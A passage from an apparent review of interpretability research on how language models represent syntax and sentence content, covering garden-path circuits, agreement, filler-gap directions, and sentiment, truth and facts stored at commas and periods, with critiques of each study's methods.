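The guitarist circuit recovers only a fifth of the model's preference (a faithfulness of 0.20), even though Hanna and Mueller automatically included every feature in the starting vectors and layer 0. The politician circuit produces 3.48 times the model's preference (a faithfulness of 3.48), and they suspect it leaves out many features that favour the garden-path reading.

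The averaging method may also have contributed. They average the ratios of the individual fragments, and a ratio becomes very large if the full model barely differs from the fully ablated one. If 23 fragments scored 1 and one scored 60, the mean would be about 3.5.

Lowering the threshold slowly brings faithfulness towards 1, but getting close takes many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand. The labelled Gemma circuits have 182 features for the politician fragments and 179 for the guitarist fragments, with faithfulness of only 0.23 and 0.07. The labelled features are influential parts of a larger mechanism. They are good evidence that the models use information about subjects and objects, but a feature's absence from the labelled set doesn't show that the model lacks it, because it may be among the hundreds left out.

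Sparse autoencoders may also distort the structure of such sentences by following their surface form more closely. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, with control sentences. A verb should resemble its object more than its subject in both types, but the similarities between autoencoder codes changed sharply between the two. The similarities hardly changed in the part of the vectors that the paper's own method treats as predictable from context.

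### Questions about the finished sentence

Once "was" has ruled out the first structure, a reader could repair it by changing only the parts that were wrong, or reanalyse the sentence by building a new structure from the words. Hanna and Mueller looked for counterparts of both in a model. They count it as repair if later positions use the subject and object features from before the disambiguating word. They count it as reanalysis if later positions ignore those features and use word-level ones instead, perhaps computing new subject and object features.

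They gave the models complete sentences and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In their example, "The boy fed the chicken smiled", somebody fed the chicken to the boy, and the boy smiled. So the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia-70M gave the same answer every time and scored 50%. Gemma-2-2b scored 70.9% on sentences of the politician kind and 83.3% on the guitarist kind. With two questions for each of 24 sentences, one answer changes the score by about 2 percentage points.

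They then built a circuit for Gemma's answers and compared it with the circuit for predicting the next token. The two shared 0.2% of their features for the politician kind and none for the guitarist kind. The most influential features for the answers had little to do with syntax. Many made "Yes" or "No" more likely and were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Strengthening the subject detectors and removing the object detectors, or the reverse, hardly changed accuracy. Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repaired the old structure nor built a new one to answer the questions.

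The conclusion is less firm than an overlap of zero suggests, because the next-token circuits covered only 7% and 23% of the behaviour. One of their ablations also gives evidence against it. They removed ten influential features at a time, including features they had found with the third kind of fragment. Removing ten that favour the garden path raised accuracy on the politician questions from 70.9% to 79.2%, while removing ten that favour the correct reading lowered it to 60.4%. These are changes of only four or five answers, but both are in the direction expected if the model uses sentence structure to answer.

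### What people and models keep of the wrong reading

People often fail to correct a misreading completely. In a 2001 study by Christianson and colleagues, which Hanna and Mueller describe, many people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" said that the man hunted the deer. Some psychologists think the old and new structures both remain and compete. Others think readers settle for an interpretation that is good enough.

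Hanna and Mueller suggest that Gemma's answering differs fundamentally from human reanalysis, because people would build new syntactic structure and Gemma apparently doesn't. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the features that determine the next token are mostly different from those that determine the answer. The evidence is hard to compare with evidence from people, because Hanna and Mueller measured features inside the model, whereas psychologists infer what readers do from reading times and answers. Gemma's wrong answers might look like lingering misreadings, but a general tendency to answer "Yes" could also produce some of them.

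Nor does the result mean that the abandoned reading has no effect later on. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, placed a garden-path sentence before the beginning of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed". The question was whether the model would then be more inclined to give "washed" an object ("washed the baby,") than to start a new clause ("washed, the baby"). To isolate the effect of the abandoned reading, Ding compared four versions of the first sentence:

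effect = ("hunted the deer" − "slept the deer") − ("hunted, the deer" − "slept, the deer")

Each term is the model's preference for an object after that version of the first sentence. Since "slept" can't take an object, only the version with "hunted" and no comma leads into the garden path. The subtraction removes the separate effects of the verb and the comma. Averaged over 22 models, the remaining effect was 76% as large as that of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. People behave similarly. In a 2006 study by van Gompel and colleagues, which Ding cites, participants completed fragments with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% of the time after the version with a comma.

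Ding used an interchange intervention to locate the source of the effect, replacing the vectors at "the deer" with vectors from the version with a comma, in which the deer is already the subject of "ran". On average, 37% of the effect remained across nine models, but only about 1% remained in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" left the effect largely intact. The vectors at "the deer" have no access to later positions, so the model cannot correct them when "ran" appears. It can only write the new structure at "ran" and later positions, and subsequent text can draw on both the original vectors and the new structure.

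Ding also found that sentences with a stronger effect did not produce more wrong answers to comprehension questions (the correlations were between −0.30 and 0.15). A model may therefore make little use of the old structure when it answers a question but still be influenced by it when it continues the text. The effect averaged 0.72 over all models, in units of log probability, but in the two smallest it was only 0.16 (GPT-2 small) and too close to zero to detect (Pythia-160M). Size alone doesn't explain this, since the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 0.86. Ding didn't test Pythia-70M.

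### Agreement across a clause

To make a verb agree with its subject, the model only has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural past the words between them. In 2024, Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit for this in Pythia-70M, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". The circuit has 86 nodes. Its faithfulness is 0.21, so it is about as incomplete as the guitarist circuit.

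The circuit has two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms directly. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move this information to the end of the clause. The model uses a similar circuit when a prepositional phrase follows the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

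In "The athlete that the managers like", the last word of the clause is also the position where the model predicts the main verb, so the information needed for that prediction has to reach it. The pathway through the end of the clause could therefore reflect either storage at a boundary or prediction of the verb. Separating the two explanations would require sentences with other words between the end of the clause and the main verb.

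*RelP* (2025) repeated this work with the same autoencoders but estimated the effects with relevance patching. It confirmed that about 100 features explain more of the behaviour than 1,500 neurons do. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller circuit in Pythia-1B without using autoencoders. For beginnings such as "The key to the cabinet", 18 neurons and a single attention head capture the main route. The head moves the information along a single direction from the subject to the position where the model makes its prediction.

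That circuit formed long after the model had learned the task. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already chose the right verb form in both sentences of 99% of the test pairs. At that stage, it relied on a larger and more diffuse set of neurons. Yao and colleagues also found that two other heads moved the information early in training. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore use different heads and neurons to carry the same information.

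### Keeping a missing object in mind across clauses

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person the man liked, so no object follows the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The model has to keep track of the filler to predict a period after "liked", because if "that" replaced "who", the sentence would need an object such as "him".

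Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for this information in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search with a single direction a of length 1. If b is the vector from the sentence with "that" and s is the vector at the same position in the sentence with "who", the intervention replaces b with

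b + (s·a − b·a) · a

This replaces b's component along the direction a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The researchers trained a to make the model predict a period instead of "him". A direction trained on some constructions also worked on others, such as "It was the boy that the man liked", and had a much larger effect there than on control tasks such as subject-verb agreement. The effect was stronger when the fillers in the two constructions were both people or both things.

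They then applied directions trained on one-clause sentences to sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked". The directions worked from "who" to "boy", largely failed from "said" to the second "the", and recovered slowly until they clearly worked again at "liked". This is a more mixed result than they report in the introduction, where they write that the shared mechanism does not seem to extend across clause boundaries. The early success is easy to explain, since up to "boy" the sentence could still have only one clause. The failure begins at "said", the first word to show that another clause is coming.

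The model still keeps the information about the filler there. Directions trained on two-clause sentences had larger effects than in the controls at nearly every position. When the filler belongs in a later clause, the model probably stores the information in a different form at first, then returns to the usual form as it gets closer to the verb that takes the filler.

### Features that detect the end of a sentence

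Other features are active on the punctuation itself. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features, lists one in layer 9 of GPT-2 small with the label "sentences that end with a period". This feature raises the scores of words that often open a sentence, such as "Luckily", "Specifically" and "Firstly".

The label is probably too broad. The feature is active on only 0.461% of tokens. If one token in 25 ends a sentence, a feature for all sentence ends would be active on 4%, almost nine times as often. The words it promotes suggest that it responds to sentences likely to be followed by a comment or an explanation, so it may depend on the sentence's content as well as on the period.

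*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) reports similar features in SmolLM2, another small model. One is active on periods and ellipses that end sentences, and another on a wider range of sentence-boundary markers. For both models, the feature labels were written by language models, and Hanna and Mueller found such labels unreliable for syntactic features. Neither source reports an intervention on these features. A feature that was equally active at the end of every sentence could help the model start a new one, but it would carry no information about the previous sentence's content.

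## How sentence content is moved to periods and commas

Researchers have used interventions to test whether a model stores a sentence's content at its punctuation marks and uses it later. Tigges and colleagues tested this for sentiment in 2023. Later studies used similar methods for truth values, and then for facts and rules.

### Sentiment at commas

Tigges and colleagues used GPT-2 small for the film reviews described earlier, and larger Pythia models for harder tasks. In each model, they looked for a direction that separates positive from negative words. One of their five methods subtracts one average from another:

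sentiment direction = mean vector at positive adjectives − mean vector at negative adjectives

The position of any other vector along this direction then measures its sentiment. In GPT-2's first layer, the five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction). None of them had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. The researchers computed the directions from adjectives alone, so if the same direction matters at commas, it isn't because they fitted it to commas.

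The sentiment direction doesn't contain all the information the model uses. Replacing the vectors in the GPT-2 circuit at the adjective and the verb reversed the model's verdict on the film 97% of the time, while replacing only their component along the sentiment direction reversed it 58.3% of the time. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to test whether the way a sentiment is expressed changes its representation beyond one shared direction.

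In the film reviews, GPT-2 collected sentiment at a noun, the second "movie", where two attention heads in layer 7 wrote it. A 2025 study of sentiment in GPT-2 did not find the expected combining of words with their context in the middle layers. That finding is about layers, so it doesn't show which token holds the resulting sentiment.

The evidence for punctuation comes from Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could handle stories about two people. A story might read: "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible. Mark loves parties, and joins them whenever possible. One day, they were invited to a grand gala. John feels very". The model should score "nervous" higher than "excited", and the researchers measured the difference.

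Several heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it. They copied the sentiment to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads copied it from there to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The sentiment therefore passes through at least two intermediate steps, first the comma and then those two words.

To compare the comma with the words, the researchers replaced what the heads copy from each position with what the heads would have copied if the preferences had been reversed. They held the attention weights fixed so that the heads could not shift attention away from the altered commas.

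| Replaced positions | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|
| The preference phrases and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The two commas contributed as much as all the words before them, but none of these changes reversed the model's answer. A complete reversal would be a change of −200%, such as from a 2-point lead for "nervous" to a 2-point lead for "excited". A change of −75% leaves a quarter of the original lead. Part of that remaining lead may come from the phrase "and avoids them whenever possible", which also reveals the preference and which the researchers did not change.

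**The effect of distance**

In a second version, each preference sentence ended with a period and came before unrelated text, such as "He has a red hat and wears it everywhere". The researchers divided the effect of replacing the periods by the effect of replacing the phrases before them.

| Unrelated tokens after each preference | Effect of the periods relative to the phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
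| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no text in between, the periods had less than a third of the effect of the words. With 22 tokens in between, they had 15% more effect than the words. This is consistent with the model using the words directly when they are near and a summary when they are far away. But the ratio could have risen because the periods mattered more or because the words mattered less, and these figures don't distinguish the two. Tigges and colleagues call the experiment a first step and suggest that summaries may become more important as models read longer texts.

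### Commas in real film reviews

The stories follow a template that puts a comma right after each preference. Real reviews don't, so Tigges and colleagues repeated the test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Accuracy was therefore 100% before any ablation, and guessing would give about 50%.

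| Ablation | Loss in score difference | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Random directions, at every token | under 1% | under 1 point |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Whole vector replaced by the average comma, at commas only | 17% | 19 points |

The researchers conclude that nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction passes through the commas. This is right for accuracy (18 out of 38, or 47%), but the share is only 25% for the score difference (18 out of 71). Accuracy changes only when the model switches from one answer to the other, so it depends heavily on how many reviews were close calls. The score difference reflects changes on every review, so it is probably the better measure of how much sentiment the commas carry. Even 25% is a lot for tokens that have no sentiment of their own and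 do not always come at the end of an opinion.

In the last two rows, replacing the whole comma vector did almost the same damage as removing only the sentiment direction. Replacing the vector removes everything specific to the review, including any sentiment that the direction misses, so for this task the direction seems to cover most of what the model uses at commas.

The random directions control for the choice of direction but not for the choice of token. If sentiment spreads to many later tokens, removing it from the same number of neutral words, such as "the" or "of", might do as much damage. The experiment shows that the model uses sentiment stored at commas, but not that it relies more on commas than on other neutral tokens.

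### Truth values at the end of a statement

Pythia-2.8b may gather sentiment at commas because opinions are common in ordinary text and useful for predicting what comes next. Marks and Tegmark found a similar effect for truth, again in models without extra training. In the experiment with Toronto and Chicago, the vectors that mattered between the city's name and the answer were at the statement's last word and its period. They then examined the vector at the period in layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B for many statements.

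This analysis omitted the worked examples that had preceded the statement, so no earlier text prompted the model to judge whether the statement was true. A later request can't affect the model's representation at the period either. These representations still clearly separated true statements from false ones. The model apparently collects evidence about truth at the end of a statement, even when nothing so far indicates that the evidence will be needed.

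That evidence could instead reflect how likely the text is. After "The city of Paris is in", the true continuation is also the likely one. Negation separates truth from likelihood, because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", where it makes the sentence false. In Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. If the vector at the period tracked only probability, true negated statements would fall on the same side as ordinary false ones.

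In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities is opposite to the direction for ordinary ones. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and later still they line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent "close association" (Paris goes with France) as well as truth. Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false but leaves the association unchanged, so among negated statements, close association goes with the false ones.

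How the vectors represent truth also depends on the model's size. The researchers compared statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" with statements using "smaller". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the vectors grouped by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, they separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". Only the 70-billion model used the same direction for both.

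A probe that detects truth at one period may therefore detect association in an earlier layer or a smaller model. The separation also appeared later for complex statements, such as two claims joined by "and". The delay makes sense if the model has to evaluate each claim before combining them.

### Facts and rules in RuleTaker

Sentiment and truth each take roughly one number, but periods can hold more than that, as Chauhan and Geiger reported in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (2024). They trained GPT-2 small on RuleTaker, a set of logic problems in simple English, and found that it gathered crucial information about facts and rules at the periods.

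*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026; first released as a preprint in 2025) is a larger study that added DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma. Its problems have the same form as the one about Harry, but most also contain sentences irrelevant to the question.

The published version adds the models' accuracy before training. GPT-2 answered 27% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek 44% and Gemma 45%. Worked examples in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers therefore trained each model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, which brought accuracy above 90%. They adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters. For the two larger models they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

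**Swapping one period**

The main interchange intervention uses two texts. The base text is "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey. If someone is happy, they are cool." The source text is "Ben is purple. Adam is cool. All happy are sad." The researchers run the model on the base text, but replace the vector at the period after "Dave is nice" with the vector at the period after "Ben is purple". Then they ask the model, "Is Ben purple?"

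Nothing in the base text mentions Ben or the colour purple, so the model should answer "unknown" if the swap has no effect. If it answers "true", the information must have come from the swapped period. The study also used questions whose expected answer is "unknown", which are weaker evidence, and reported a single interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for both kinds of question.

Even an answer of "true" doesn't prove that the vector contains the whole sentence. The question already includes both "Ben" and "purple", so the vector only has to contain enough to match them. It would be useful to add a question that mixes the two texts, such as "Is Ben nice?". A model that has stored the fact should answer "unknown", while a model that has stored only that Ben appeared somewhere might answer "true".

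In another set of swaps, the researchers replaced all the words of the first sentence but kept its period. Together with the ablations, these experiments suggest a route that sentence information takes through GPT-2.

### The route through GPT-2

GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and each intervention acts on the output of one layer.

| Experiment in GPT-2 | Layers where it has this result |
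|---|---|
| Erasing only the periods makes the model fail | 0 to 4 |
| Swapping the first period transfers the most information | 4 |
| Keeping only the periods preserves the answer | 7 |
| Keeping only the question mark preserves the answer | 4, and 7 to 11 |
| Erasing only the question mark makes the model fail | 4, and 7 to 11 |

In the first few layers, the content of the first sentence is still at its words. Swapping the words often changes the answer in these layers, but does so much less often in later ones. The swap at the period has its largest effect at layer 4, about where swapping the words loses most of its effect. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the content moves from the words to the period in these early layers. The preprint reported that the drop in the words' effect ended at layer 4, while the published version reports only a pronounced drop there, which is a weaker match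 with the peak at the period.

A relay would produce a peak at a single layer because a swap, like an erasure, can come too early or too late. If heads in layer 4 copy the sentence's content to its period, and heads in layer 5 copy it from there to later positions, only a swap right after layer 4 would replace the content while the period alone holds it.

The content then moves from the periods to the question mark. After layer 7, the model can answer if the researchers keep either only the periods or only the question mark. From there to layer 11, keeping only the question mark is enough. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the transfer happens at layer 7.

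The second sentence and its period followed a similar pattern, but with lower IIA in the final layers. The published version also includes swaps with a line break or the word "END" in place of the period, and plots the results without discussing them. These controls are useful because the swaps should work at all three markers if content gathers at whatever marks the end of a sentence, but only at the period if the model has learned something specific about periods.

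### Results that do not fit a simple relay

Erasing the periods after layer 0 already makes GPT-2 fail, although they have had only one layer to collect sentence content. The words are still intact then and could refill the periods in layers 1 to 4. Chauhan and colleagues note the mismatch themselves. If periods collect content gradually, erasing them should do more damage in each successive layer, whereas if they hold it all from the start, the swap should work equally well in all of the early layers.

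Zeroing also erases the token's identity, though. A head that collects information at periods may then not detect the period, so the refill doesn't happen. The swap avoids this problem because it replaces one period with another. The peak in the swap is therefore better evidence of where the content is than the early-layer ablations are.

**Keeping more tokens can make the model's answers worse.** GPT-2 answered well when the researchers kept only the question mark after layer 4. It did badly when they erased only the periods after that layer, even though this left the question mark and every word intact. The researchers suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, erased the periods, and kept one in 15, one in 5, one in 2, or four in 5 of the remaining tokens. Accuracy was high when they kept few of these tokens and fell as they kept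 more.

Zeroing shifts attention, which could explain this result. If only the periods are zeroed, a head copies more from the words than usual and adds irrelevant content to the question mark. If the words are zeroed too, the head has little to copy, and the answer already forming at the question mark remains.

On this account, GPT-2 may need the periods after layer 4 partly to keep attention away from the words, regardless of what information the periods hold. Mean ablation of the periods would test this. If accuracy stayed high, little of the damage from zeroing them would come from losing stored facts.

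The question mark is enough after layer 4, not enough after layers 5 and 6, and enough again from layer 7. This is odd because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so information present after layer 4 should normally still be present after layer 5. Layers 5 and 6 might temporarily mix in other content, or the isolated good result after layer 4 could be an artefact of the erasure.

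A bigger problem with the layer 7 result is that the periods cannot contain any information about the question. The question comes after the facts and rules, and a period has no access to later positions. When the researchers keep only the periods, they erase every vector that contains information about the question. The model would then have to answer "Is Harry round?" without knowing whom or what the question concerns.

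High accuracy in that condition can't come from a transfer of stored facts alone. The right answer may often be predictable from the facts and rules, for example if the questions are usually about a conclusion that follows from them. Some prompts may have had a period after the question, or the erasure may have been incomplete. Running the trained model on prompts without a question would measure how predictable the answers are. If its accuracy stayed high, the high accuracy in some of the other ablations might also come from guessing.

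The prompt appears to end with the question mark, so the model's answer would be read from the question mark's vector. That vector is therefore bound to be necessary and sufficient after the last layer, and any model would have difficulty answering without it in the layers just before. Four or five of the layers in which GPT-2 depends on punctuation may therefore reflect only the place where it answers. These layers count towards the study's main result, that periods and question marks together are necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers.

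If the question mark needs no information from other positions after layer 7, the model has four layers left to work out or format the answer there. Having the model answer at a different token could separate the question mark's role as a sentence boundary from its role in producing the answer. For instance, if the prompt continued with "Answer:", the question mark would be an ordinary boundary token, and its importance in the late layers would be evidence about that role.

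**No other tokens served as a control.** A problem with several facts and rules has many periods, so erasing the same number of nouns might also make GPT-2 fail. The swaps of subjects and adjectives are the closest thing to a control. In GPT-2, they worked well in the early layers and poorly in the later ones, like the swap of the whole sentence. This fits the idea that content leaves the words, but it doesn't show where the content goes.

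Swapping the first period provides the strongest remaining evidence. The swap changes only one vector, keeps that vector realistic, and has its largest effect at a plausible layer. It supports the first half of the route, from the words to the period. The evidence for the second half, from the period to the question mark, comes mainly from ablations that are hard to interpret.

### Conditional and universal rules

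Chauhan and colleagues also tested whether the type of rule affects how a model processes it. They swapped the vector for the rule's last word, just before the period. For a conditional rule, the base text might contain "If Dave is nice then he is happy", and the source "If Ram is cool then he is great". They replaced the vector for "happy" with the vector for "great", then asked the model "Is Dave great?" For a universal rule, they did the same with "All blue things are nice" and "All green things are great", then asked whether all blue things are great.

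| | GPT-2 | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rules, IIA in the first layer | about 50% | about 30% | about 25% |
| Conditional rules, layer by which IIA has dropped | 6 | about 4 | about 7 |
| Universal rules, lowest IIA in any layer | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |

For conditional rules, the last word matters in the early layers, and after that the model has already copied the necessary information from it. In GPT-2 this takes until layer 6, where IIA is down to about 5%. That is slightly later than the peak at the first period, but close enough that the same kind of movement could explain both.

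For universal rules, Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models return to the last word in every layer, but the 40% probably reflects the baseline of accidental matches discussed earlier. In DeepSeek and Gemma, IIA is constant across layers, so if it ends at the baseline, it is at the baseline in every layer and the swap never worked in these two models. GPT-2's IIA varies across layers, so some transfer probably took place there.

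A second experiment also found a difference between conditional and universal rules. The researchers replaced one layer's entire output with another's and measured how much the score of the right answer fell. Each layer seemed to have its own function with conditional rules, while the layers were easier to exchange with universal rules. The researchers speculate that conditional rules are harder for the models. This experiment doesn't depend on the baseline for the word swaps, so it is separate evidence of a difference. But it replaces the vectors at every position at once, so it can't show whether punctuation is involved.

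### Weaker effects in DeepSeek and Gemma

In DeepSeek, swapping the first period gave an IIA of just above 20% in the early layers, which jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back to about 20%. If 20% is the rate of accidental matches, the swap at layer 4 transferred the information in about half of the cases that would not have matched by accident, since (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5. Swapping the first sentence's words became much less effective at the same layer. GPT-2 showed the same pattern, and the narrow peak is again consistent with a relay.

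The ablations show much less. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient only in DeepSeek's first layer. This is surprising because each mark has had only one chance to copy anything from the words by then. Punctuation was also sufficient, but not necessary, in the last layer tested.

That combination shouldn't occur after a model's true last layer. If the question mark determines the answer there, erasing it must destroy the answer. If another token determines the answer, keeping only punctuation can't preserve it. The study lists DeepSeek as having 24 layers in one place and 22 in another, so the last layer tested may not have been the model's last.

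DeepSeek can pass information through a period without depending on it. If it also keeps the fact at the words that state it, or copies the fact directly to the question, it can recover the fact when the period is ablated. The swap tests whether information passes through the period, while the ablation tests whether the model needs the period. Only the ablation showed a large difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek.

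In Gemma, swapping the first period had almost no effect. Punctuation was sufficient after layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both necessary and sufficient in any layer. As in the other models, swapping the words of the first sentence had an effect in the early layers but not in later ones. The content therefore leaves the words in Gemma too, but it doesn't seem to gather at the period that ends the sentence. It may go directly to the words of the rules or to the question, but the study did not test those positions.

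### What could explain the difference between models

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with a short context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once, may compress information more. They rank GPT-2 as having the shortest window, followed by DeepSeek and then Gemma, which would match the order of the results. But their own table lists windows of about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. By those figures, DeepSeek has the longest window but the intermediate result, so window length can't explain the order.

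Model size doesn't explain it well either. The smallest of the three models in this study depends most on punctuation, but Pythia-2.8b, which relied on commas in the sentiment experiments, is larger than all three. Marks and Tegmark also found truth values at the end of statements in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues expect summaries to matter more in larger models that read longer texts, the opposite of what Chauhan and colleagues propose. The tasks are different, so both could be right about the cases they studied.

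The difference in training methods is a more serious problem for the comparison. Training all of GPT-2's parameters on RuleTaker could have created a new mechanism, because every fact and rule in that data ends with a period. LoRA changes the larger models less, so they may still rely on mechanisms they already had. In that case, the dependence on periods would come from the training method rather than from GPT-2 itself. Applying LoRA to GPT-2, or training all the parameters of one of the larger models, would distinguish between the two explanations.

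The models also learned from different material. DeepSeek-Coder is a programming model, and in code a period usually connects two names instead of ending a sentence, so storing a summary there may be less useful. Chauhan and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model. They describe their explanations as speculative, and the three models differ in too many ways to tell from the data which explanation is right.

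It is unclear which version of GPT-2 the paper started from. The main text describes the starting models as unmodified, but the appendix describes GPT-2 as a version trained to write patent claims, while linking to OpenAI's original. Patent claims are long and heavily punctuated, so earlier training on them could affect how the model uses periods.

### Periods in models that read in both directions

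All the models so far read from left to right, so the period is one of the few positions with access to the whole sentence. Masked language models such as BERT predict hidden words from the text on both sides, and every position can draw on every other one. If models store content at the period because it has access to the whole sentence, masked models should be less likely to do so.

Researchers tested where such models keep the information they need to interpret a pronoun. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" refers to George. The researchers used interchange interventions to swap vectors between the two versions at different positions, and found no systematic role for the final period. Information from the last word can move directly to the pronoun's position without first being collected at a later token.

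This fits the idea that reading direction matters, but the task might also explain it. The pronoun and the word that determines its meaning are in the same sentence, and nothing after the period depends on the answer, so a left-to-right model might also make no use of the period. A fairer comparison would give a masked model the RuleTaker problems, where answering a question requires facts from several sentences back.

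## What the vector at a period contains

The period swaps in GPT-2 small show that a period's vector contains some information from the sentence, but not how much. McCoy and colleagues tested how much it contains by training a separate network to write out the whole sentence from that vector alone.

### Rebuilding a sentence from its period

The study tested seven models with public weights: GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and versions of Llama 3.1, Pythia, OLMo 2, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 with 8 to 27 billion parameters. It took the period's vector at five depths in each model: after the first layer, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and after the last layer.

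The network that rebuilds the text, called a decoder, is a six-layer transformer. It receives one vector and writes out the words in order. The researchers trained new decoders for each model, depth and kind of text, and tested them on texts outside the training set.

| Kind of text | Example | Texts rebuilt word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | "The spy helped the poet." | All, in every model at every depth |
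| Lists of three to five nouns | "lion, trouble, kindness." | Typically above 85% |
| Complex sentences | "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." | Typically above 50% |

A text counted as rebuilt only if every word was right and in the right place, which is a strict test for long sentences. The complex example has eight words other than "the", so a decoder that independently got each of them right 92% of the time would rebuild the whole sentence only about half the time.

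The perfect score on simple sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because each sentence carries little information. With 80 nouns and 16 verbs, there are 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 such sentences, so 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. Identifying a list of five different nouns from the vocabulary of 300 takes about 41 answers. The models' vectors contain between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, which is plenty of room for either.

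More surprisingly, the simple sentences were fully recoverable after the first layer, when the vector at the period had received information from the words only once. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the period swap worked best after layer 4. A decoder can therefore recover a sentence from the vector at its period well before the layer where a swap has the most effect.

### How one vector can keep the words in order

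To rebuild "dogs chase cats", the decoder needs information about who is chasing whom. A plain sum of word vectors loses this information, as it did for the captain and the baker. If "dogs" is (3, 1), "chase" is (2, 2) and "cats" is (1, 2), the sum is (6, 5) for both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs".

McCoy and colleagues propose that the models use something close to a tensor product representation, a format that Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, described in 1990. In this format, each word is a "filler" that occupies a "role", such as subject or object, and roles have vectors too. The tensor product combines a filler with its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other:

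(a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd)

If the subject role is (1, 0), the verb role is (1, 1) and the object role is (0, 1), the two sentences get different totals.

| | "dogs chase cats" | "cats chase dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | dogs ⊗ subject = (3, 0, 1, 0) | cats ⊗ subject = (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| Verb | chase ⊗ verb = (2, 2, 2, 2) | chase ⊗ verb = (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| Object | cats ⊗ object = (0, 1, 0, 2) | dogs ⊗ object = (0, 3, 0, 1) |
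| Sum | (5, 3, 3, 4) | (3, 5, 4, 3) |

Two dimensions are enough to tell these sentences apart, but three role vectors in two dimensions can't be independent, so a linear calculation can't read out any role exactly. One that picks out the subject here also picks up some of the verb or the object. With independent role vectors, a linear calculation recovers each word exactly. McCoy and colleagues used role vectors of 100 numbers each, more than enough for three roles.

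The last step is a linear transformation, which mixes the products together and gives the result the same length as the model's own vectors:

v = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector of a word and rᵢ is the vector of its role. W and b are the same for every sentence. If each word vector and each role vector has 100 numbers, there are 10,000 products, and W reduces them to a few thousand numbers. A badly chosen W would lose the word order again. In the example, a W that adds the first two numbers together and the last two together gives (8, 7) for both sentences.

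Attention can produce vectors of this form without computing a tensor product, because each head takes a weighted sum. Suppose one head gives the subject a weight of 0.1 and the object 0.3, and another gives the subject 0.3 and the object 0.1. If these weights depended only on a word's position, the combined output of the heads would have the form W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ), and each position's role vector would list the weights the heads give it. In real models, the weights also depend on the words, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how the models build their vectors.

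**Testing the format.** They adjusted the formula's word vectors, role vectors, W and b until its output was as close as possible to the models' real vectors at the periods, a method they call DISCOVER. They then gave the formula's output to the decoder, which they had trained only on real vectors. The decoder still rebuilt every simple sentence. For lists, with positions as roles, it did about as well as with real vectors.

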